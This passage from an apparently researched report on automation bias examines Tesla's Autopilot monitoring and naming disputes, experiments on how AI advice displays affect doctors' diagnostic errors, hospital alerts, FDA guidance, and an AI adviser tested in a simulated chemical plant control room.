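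- The checks became stricter near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- Drivers whom the car repeatedly forced out of Autopilot lost access for a week, after five times in some cars and three in others, depending on the cabin camera.
- Drivers could choose to turn Autopilot on with a single pull of the lever. With this setting, overriding the steering also turned off cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.

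Larger text helps only if the driver looks at the screen. The single-pull setting is a better fix for the crashes in which drivers unknowingly cancelled Autosteer, because it makes the car slow down when Autosteer is cancelled, which is hard to miss. But Tesla left the setting off by default in the recalled cars, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while driving.

The recall also left drivers free to use Autopilot away from highways. In 2019 a driver in Florida using Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone, and his Model S went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million in damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Three state attorneys general have since asked the appeal court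 to overturn the verdict or reduce the damages. If Tesla had confined Autopilot to highways without junctions, the driver could not have relied on it on that road, and no prompt to stay attentive would have been necessary.

NHTSA opened a query into the recall in April 2024, after finding 20 crashes in cars that had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six were skids on slippery roads and five followed accidental steering overrides. The agency's test centre also found no difference in when warnings began between cars without the update and updated cars with the cabin camera covered. Fortune (2024) reported this more broadly, as no difference between the warnings before and after the recall. The narrower finding is still a problem, because a driver who covers the camera may face much the same check as before. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told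 Fortune that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

Some crashes would happen even after a successful fix, so twenty crashes do not show that the recall failed. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update, and for any tests of the changes on human drivers. The most useful comparison would come from the first weeks of the update, when many cars still had the old software. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The query still appears to be open as of December 2026.

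### Looser monitoring in Full Self-Driving

Tesla has moved towards Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable paid system that also handles junctions and city streets. It is still Level 2, but drivers do not have to keep their hands on the wheel. TechSpot reported that Tesla moved Autosteer from its standard equipment to this package in January 2026.

Full Self-Driving uses the cabin camera to track the driver's eyes. According to Electrek, looking down for too long triggers a warning and eventually a "strike", and five strikes suspend the system. This check should be harder to satisfy without looking at the road than a torque check. But Tesla relaxed the rules in 2025. It made the monitoring less sensitive to brief glances without listing the change in its release notes, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. It also began removing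 strikes after 3.5 days without a new one, down from seven, Teslarati reported.

In December 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the system would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. Tesla's Model Y manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features, and texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. *Issue 412* of Tesletter, a newsletter for Tesla owners, describes a 2026 version of the system whose strictness depends on the speed profile the driver chooses. In tests, it warned drivers quickly in the fast "Mad Max" profile but let them use a phone for long periods in "Standard". Tesla also improved the eye tracking, especially for drivers with glasses and in difficult light.

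A warning for every glance at a mirror or the screen would soon become a nuisance, which is an argument for fewer prompts, but that argument does not apply to extended phone use. The drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study quickly learned the limits the car enforced, and drivers of newer Teslas will probably do the same, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

A driver who looks away until the car gives a warning also depends on the car to detect its own limits. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation into Full Self-Driving in fog, glare and other conditions of poor visibility (NHTSA, 2026). According to the agency's summary, the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras' visibility was poor or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Automation bias makes such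 missing or late warnings especially dangerous.

### Is the name part of the problem?

A product's name sets drivers' expectations before they see any prompt. NHTSA thought "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control, whereas other manufacturers used words such as "assist" or "team". California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted a judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla's marketing had also described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

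The judge reasoned that a consumer would expect a car with Full Self-Driving Capability to travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention", as quoted in *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags "autopilot" as misleading*. A lawyer for Tesla told the hearing that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained the need for supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Both claims can be true, because a driver who sees the name every day may read the explanation only once.

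The California DMV gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that Tesla had dropped the word from its marketing in the state (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The company also asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026).

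Inside the car, Tesla also renamed "Navigate on Autopilot" to "Navigate on Autosteer", according to release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla Rebrands Autopilot Features in New 2026.2.9 Software Update* (2026). "Autosteer" is more accurate because it describes one task. But a later version replaced "Autopilot" with "Self-Driving" in the car's menus, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. Without the word "supervised" beside it, "Self-Driving" implies more capability than "Autopilot" did.

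The California ruling concerned what consumers would believe, and the judge did not have to decide whether the name changed how people drove. Tesla could help answer that question by comparing prompts per mile before and after the renaming, because the release notes described no change in how the features behaved. The comparison would need to account for other features in the same update and for owners who formed their expectations under the old name.

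### Why Tesla's crash figures are hard to compare

Tesla argues that its software makes driving much safer. In a 2026 letter questioning the company's data, the Office of Senator Markey quotes a claim of "85% less crashes" based on a revised Tesla method.

Tesla's crash figures are hard to interpret partly because they leave out many crashes. Tesla receives automatic crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and then only if the car has a mobile signal and its antenna survives. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in just 18% of crashes reported to the police. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look more than five times as safe as they are. Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven by hand reduces this problem, because Tesla usually calculates both published rates the same way.

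Drivers also tend to use partial automation on highways, which have the lowest fatal crash rates of any roads. Suppose that cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and twice per million miles elsewhere, and that Autopilot makes no difference. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles are on highways, the crash rates per million miles are:

Autopilot: (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 2) = 0.65

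Manual: (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 2) = 1.55

Autopilot would appear to prevent 58% of crashes without preventing any. These numbers are invented, but any fair comparison has to match the roads.

Other comparisons are unfair to Tesla. Most rival manufacturers learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims, so Tesla's automatic reporting can make its record look worse. For this reason, NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of report counts. Crashes can also look like Autopilot failures when the driver had overridden the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator in a fatal crash into a Texas house. A more insistent attention prompt would not necessarily have prevented that crash.

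IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions, and its president compared the technology to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. But the clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars, so they do not establish whether Tesla's system prevents crashes.

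## Medical AI: experiments on how a machine's answer is shown

Medical researchers can give two groups of doctors the same X-rays or written cases and change only what the computer shows them. Accident investigators cannot make this comparison, because they cannot rerun an accident with a different display. The medical experiments leave little doubt that wrong advice from a computer leads doctors, including specialists, to wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided. The results are much less consistent on which kind of display prevents these errors.

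Most of the experiments are artificial. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Thirty-six concerned diagnosis, twelve used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers controlled, and only two took place in ordinary clinical care. A simulated AI lets researchers choose when the advice is wrong, but the clinicians know that their mistakes won't harm any patients.

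### How strongly wrong advice pulls doctors

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, produced some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A simulated system, which they believed was a new AI product, suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

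| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of each drop comes from losing the help of a right suggestion. Even so, the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

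Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. Some scans had AI marks on harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a small effect on the experts. The task may also explain the difference from the mammogram study, because a reader can check a marked artery by looking at it, but a suggested category gives no particular spot to check.

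Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites an early experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers using it reported one, compared with 46% of those working without it. Skitka's students made the same error of omission.

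Newer trials test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

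Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, and on the leading diagnosis alone it was 18 points. Both differences are averages over all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors was about twice as large.

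The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians, but the trial cannot show how much it helped, because every participant had it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show that these physicians would have done better on their own. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so making the advice optional gave little protection.

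### Does an explanation help doctors catch mistakes?

One possible remedy is to show why the machine reached its answer, so that a doctor can spot bad reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An ordinary AI model with explanations, shown as highlighted images, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse that loss.

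The kind of explanation matters too. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Half of the design compared two kinds of explanation, a box drawn around the suspicious area of the patient's X-ray and a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare it with.

| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
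|---|---|---|
| Box on the patient's X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The box made correct advice more useful, and the small difference between the designs when the advice was wrong could be due to chance. Taking the figures at face value, the box is the better design whenever the advice is right more than 25% of the time. But neither design protected physicians much from wrong advice. Physicians also followed both correct and wrong advice faster when they saw the box, which suggests they checked it less.

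A box or heatmap may add little once a doctor has the AI's answer. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's answer. Adding a heatmap of the areas that influenced the answer raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two.

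Language models can give a reasoned argument instead of a picture. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to receive advice in one of three formats or no advice. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The advice came from GPT-4, which is older than today's models, and the researchers left its mistakes in.

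| Format of the advice | Radiologists | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no advice | How often radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 30 | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

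Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice errors, but their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. They may have done better overall partly because their advice was right more often. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. That analysis also removed many of the cases where advice could make a difference, so it does not settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

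The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. But the answers were wrong on different cases in each format, and some errors are easier to spot than others. A fairer test would show the same wrong diagnosis first in all three formats.

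### Should the doctor or the machine go first?

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think before they see or accept advice. The simplest is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion a person sees.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they wrote their own answers. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis at the start. The other wrote its own answers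 using conventional sources, pasted them into the system with the case, and then chose whether to revise them.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional sources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient. Jackson and colleagues found one other study of order, and its results also favoured showing the advice first.

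Cognitive forcing may still be useful. When the AI is usually better than the physician, anchoring on its answer mostly helps. Committing to a judgement first should help when the advice is wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors. Their physicians who judged first made better decisions after consulting the AI in 36% of cases and worse ones in 8%. An experiment that independently varied both the order of advice and the presence of planted errors would show how much protection the extra step gives and what its drawbacks are.

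The physician's answers also influenced the AI's analysis, even though the model had been told to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. A physician who sees the AI agree may take this as independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the physician's own answers. Developers can prevent this by sending the model only the case and adding the physician's answers after the model has finished.

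The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the same physicians who later saw the AI's second opinion, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The gains are still encouraging compared with earlier results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested an ordinary chatbot on the same cases. Physicians who used it did not improve significantly, although the chatbot alone did much better than they did. Everett and colleagues credit their gains to the structured interface, which is plausible, but their participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

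### Showing how sure the machine is

A system can show a probability or rating with its answer, so that doctors know when to check more carefully. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the AI was highly certain. A high score may discourage doctors from checking, which would make high-certainty mistakes the hardest to catch.

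For the 220 physicians who read chest X-rays, the effect of the displayed confidence depended on their expertise and which explanation they saw. When the AI's advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with the box than with the typical X-ray only if the AI reported high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it reported low confidence. One display may therefore not suit both groups.

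Wording can also convey certainty. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians agreed with AI more often when it told them what to do than when it presented the same kind of information neutrally. A designer who wants doctors to weigh the AI's advice can therefore try neutral wording before adding features.

The most promising recent test is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence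 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians got both cues together, so the trial does not show which one worked. The traffic light also changed more than the presentation, because it added the opinion of three other models. Those models may be better at spotting errors that a researcher has inserted than mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could be green even though the answer was wrong. Researchers need to test such a rating on errors that ChatGPT makes by itself before hospitals rely on it.

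### Keeping the AI's answer on file

A doctor who overrules an AI may worry about how the disagreement will look if the patient later sues. Bernstein and colleagues tested whether this concern changes doctors' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and said whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They first read the X-rays without AI, and in later sessions they saw results labelled "normal" or "abnormal", which they thought came from different AI programs. The researchers had chosen every result themselves and made twelve of them wrong.

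In one session the radiologists were told that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session the result stayed on file and a box also marked the suspicious area. The table covers only the X-rays the AI got wrong, and it excludes one radiologist who had guessed that the study was about their own behaviour.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Unneeded follow-up when the AI said "abnormal" |
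|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The harm from wrong results is clear even in this small study, but the effect of keeping the result on file is much less certain. With five radiologists and four missed cancers, each percentage in the middle column comes from only 20 readings, so the gap between keeping and deleting the result is about one reading. In the right-hand column, the gap is about two readings out of 40. Only the second gap was statistically significant.

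The box seems to have helped more, although it appeared only when the AI reported something abnormal. The researchers suggest that it saved the radiologists effort on those X-rays and left them more attention for the supposedly normal ones. But the session with the box always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same X-rays three times.

Radiologists in an experiment face no lawsuits, so the effect could be larger in practice. Even so, deleting the AI result is a doubtful remedy, because it would make a hospital's mistakes harder to investigate. Investigators at Three Mile Island and Toledo could work out what operators had seen because the plants kept records. A hospital could instead keep the result and record the doctor's reason for disagreeing with it, which would also give the doctor some protection, but Bernstein and colleagues did not test this.

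### What studies of lay people add

Lay volunteers are cheaper to recruit than radiologists, so researchers can use them to compare more designs. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three experiments with lay volunteers. In one, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

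Explanations did much better on verbal logic questions. In a separate experiment, 80 people saw answers that were right 60% of the time:

| What people saw | Their accuracy | Wrong AI answers they corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

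A likely reason is that people can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, but cannot easily check a verbal account of a visual pattern. This might also explain why heatmaps have not helped doctors much. Even with the best format, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. The 210 participants could not see the puzzle pieces an AI was placing, and judged from its messages whether it had chosen the right piece. With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements. When the messages described the piece precisely and also expressed doubt about the wrong placements, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

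The researchers had added the hedging themselves, knowing which placements were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, it identified errors only slightly better than chance, and the hedging could do more harm than good. Similarly, a traffic light on a diagnosis can help only if the red lights appear mostly on wrong diagnoses.

The best-known test of cognitive forcing also used lay people. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 online participants to choose ingredients that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion only after deciding for themselves, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the suggestion and its explanation appeared straight away. But participants liked the most effective designs least. Busy doctors would probably like a compulsory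 delay even less, and might find a way round it.

People are also poor judges of how a display affects them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product reviews and AI summaries of them. The summaries influenced people more when they saw them first, and people often underestimated the summaries' influence. Similarly, for the 220 physicians reading chest X-rays, the type of explanation changed their diagnoses but had no clear effect on how useful they rated the advice. Doctors' preferences, like those of the Navy's sailors, are therefore weak evidence that a display reduces mistakes.

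The mechanisms probably carry over from lay people to doctors, since both groups anchor on early advice and miss errors that the AI presents confidently. The effect sizes do not carry over, because a volunteer who knows little about logic puzzles has good reason to follow an AI that is right 60% of the time, whereas a specialist may know better. Lay studies are most useful for choosing which designs to test on clinicians.

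### Hospital alerts

In these experiments, people were already looking at the advice, but on a hospital ward, automated output often arrives as an alert while a clinician is doing something else. Prescribing software, for example, checks each order for dangerous interactions, allergies and doses, and may open a warning box. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

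Many of those overrides may have been sensible, as with air traffic controllers' nuisance alerts. A doctor may already know about a drug interaction and be monitoring the patient's blood for it.

Sepsis alerts can be wrong far more often than they are right. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model from the records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. About 7% of the patients developed sepsis. At the alert setting they studied, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays, or 6,971, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. The positive predictive value was:

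(2,552 − 1,709) ÷ 6,971 = 12%

A clinician who responded to every alert would find sepsis in about one in eight flagged patients, and the system would never flag two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Making the alert louder could not fix the false alarms or the missed cases.

Even when an alert is accurate, designers have to choose between interrupting the clinician and leaving a passive message on the screen. Passive messages are easy to ignore. In 2009 Lo and colleagues tested a passive message that reminded doctors to order blood tests with certain drugs. Doctors who had the reminder ordered the tests 41% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who did not.

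Interruptions change behaviour more, and can cause harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to an alert that nearly blocked them from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Clinicians dropped the combination after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% under usual practice. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. These two trials tested different tasks, so they do not measure the effect of interruption on its own. They do suggest using alerts this restrictive only for drug combinations that are almost never right, and giving clinicians a quick way to override them.

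An alert that gets a clinician's attention is also no use unless the clinician can respond effectively. In a trial with 6,030 patients at six American hospitals, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested pop-up alerts for sudden kidney injury. The injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of cases with alerts and 20.9% without. At the two non-teaching hospitals, more patients died in the alert group, 15.6% against 8.6%. The researchers could not explain this difference, and it may be due to chance in a small subgroup, but it is a reason to test even an apparently harmless alert before installing it everywhere.

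Short trials can also miss alert fatigue, which builds up over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour after repeated use. They divide the effect of advice into two parts:

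Total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what happens when clinicians first get the advice. The habituation effect is the further change once they are used to it. Suppose an alert raises the share of correct decisions by six percentage points on its first day, but four of those points are lost as clinicians begin to dismiss it. A one-day trial would measure a gain of six points, but the hospital would eventually get only two. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the alert at different times for different clinicians to separate the two effects. This design also shows whether clinicians do worse after the alert is removed than they did before it was introduced, which is the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared.

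### What right advice gains

Experiments with planted errors measure harm well, but they make AI look worse than it is, because real systems are usually wrong less often. The study by Jabbour and colleagues gives a rough sense of the balance. The ordinary model gained 4.4 points and the biased one lost 11.3. If a hospital's system behaved like the biased model for a share *b* of its patients and like the ordinary model for the rest, it would break even when:

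11.3 × *b* = 4.4 × (1 − *b*), so *b* = 28%

Below that share, the hospital does better on average, although the patients who get the biased advice are still worse off. If those patients all belong to one group, such as the very old, the average would hide a serious problem.

The best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks. In results published in 2025, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening. They made 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly increased.

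Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not enough to show a benefit. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which women discover between screenings and which tend to be more dangerous. Results from early 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the reduction in readings did not lead to more missed cancers.

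The radiologists in the MASAI trial could have been misled by the AI, as those in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were. They probably did well partly because the real AI was much more accurate than the experiment's simulated one, which was wrong 30% of the time. The workflow probably helped too, because it used the AI to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read. The trial tested the AI, workflow and display together, so its results don't show how much the display contributed.

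Better sepsis alerts may also save lives. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five American hospitals that used an alert called TREWS. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower. But the hospitals did not assign prompt responses at random, and clinicians may respond faster to patients who would do better anyway.

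Clinicians in ordinary practice can also underuse advice. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would look the same if the doctors had ignored the clinical suggestions.

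### The FDA's guidance on automation bias

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software as a device unless it meets conditions that Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One condition is that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption, so the FDA would still regulate the radiology tools in these experiments. A program that suggests diagnoses from a written case might be exempt.

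The FDA explained how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued in September 2022 and revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the agency said that automation bias is more likely when software offers a single answer instead of a list of options, or when a professional has too little time to consider other information. In 2026 it relaxed its position on single answers, saying that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against otherwise qualifying software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate.

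The concern about time fits the evidence from accidents, where operators often had only seconds to question what they saw. The preference for lists has weaker support. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came first in a list of five than when it appeared alone. The study was not designed to test the FDA's assumption, and the cases differed between formats, but it suggests that a developer should test a list on clinicians, with some wrong answers at the top, before counting it as a safeguard.

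## Chemical and nuclear control rooms: tests of AI guidance for operators

An AI adviser can detect a fault in a plant, tell the operator what is wrong and recommend what to do, sometimes before the first alarm sounds. The operators at Toledo had no such adviser. In a simulator experiment with 92 people, those with an adviser reacted to two fairly simple faults much faster than those without one, but they did no better in a third scenario, which had an alarm flood. Engineers have also built language-model assistants for nuclear plants. Their tests so far show what the software can do, but not how well licensed reactor operators work with it.

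### One simulated plant, four control rooms

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the experiment, which used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The plant had 80 alarms. Operators had three screens: an overview, a diagram of whichever section they opened, and a support panel with the alarm list. Most of the participants were master's students in chemical engineering in Turin, and a few were doctoral students or professors. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, they faced three scenarios in the same order:

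1. The automatic control of a methanol tank's pressure fails, and nitrogen stops flowing in. The pressure drops as a pump draws methanol out, so the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
3. A cooling control fails, and only a worker out in the plant can repair it. The operator has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during an alarm flood.

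The researchers divided the participants equally among four set-ups, each of which changed one thing:

- White alarms with no priorities, and procedures on paper
- Alarms coloured by priority, and procedures on paper
- Coloured alarms, and procedures on the support panel
- Coloured alarms, procedures on the panel, and an AI adviser

### How the adviser works

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built the adviser in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* around an influence diagram, not a language model. The diagram is a network of probabilities that links the plant's measurements, possible faults, available actions and their consequences. Much of the network comes from the physical equations of the process.

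It first looks for readings that do not belong together. In automatic mode, for example, nitrogen should flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour, so a low flow in that mode is suspicious. The adviser measures the conflict like this:

Conflict = log [P(automatic) × P(low flow) ÷ P(automatic and low flow)]

Suppose the control is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together 9% of the time. If the model gives the combination a probability of only 1%, the conflict is log 9, which is above zero. The adviser then checks whether assuming a particular fault, such as a failed control valve, would remove the conflict. If so, it reports that fault.

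The adviser then predicts the plant's state over the next ten minutes, one minute at a time, and compares the possible actions. Each bad outcome has a cost, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion. The adviser multiplies each cost by the outcome's probability and recommends the action with the lowest expected cost.

The influence diagram can only give a range, such as 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error in the simulator, picks an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the range, the adviser shows the range instead. This is a sensible safeguard because engineers can inspect the diagram's reasoning much more easily than the second program's.

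A box at the bottom right of the support panel shows the operator the fault, its likely consequences and a short list of steps. A purple button turns white when the operator accepts the advice, but the AI system never moves a valve itself.

### What each change achieved

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared each group with the one before it, using data from 87 participants. Colouring the alarms by priority reduced the number of alarms in the first scenario and made no measurable difference in the second. In the third, fewer people with coloured alarms let the reactor overheat, although their temperature settings were less accurate.

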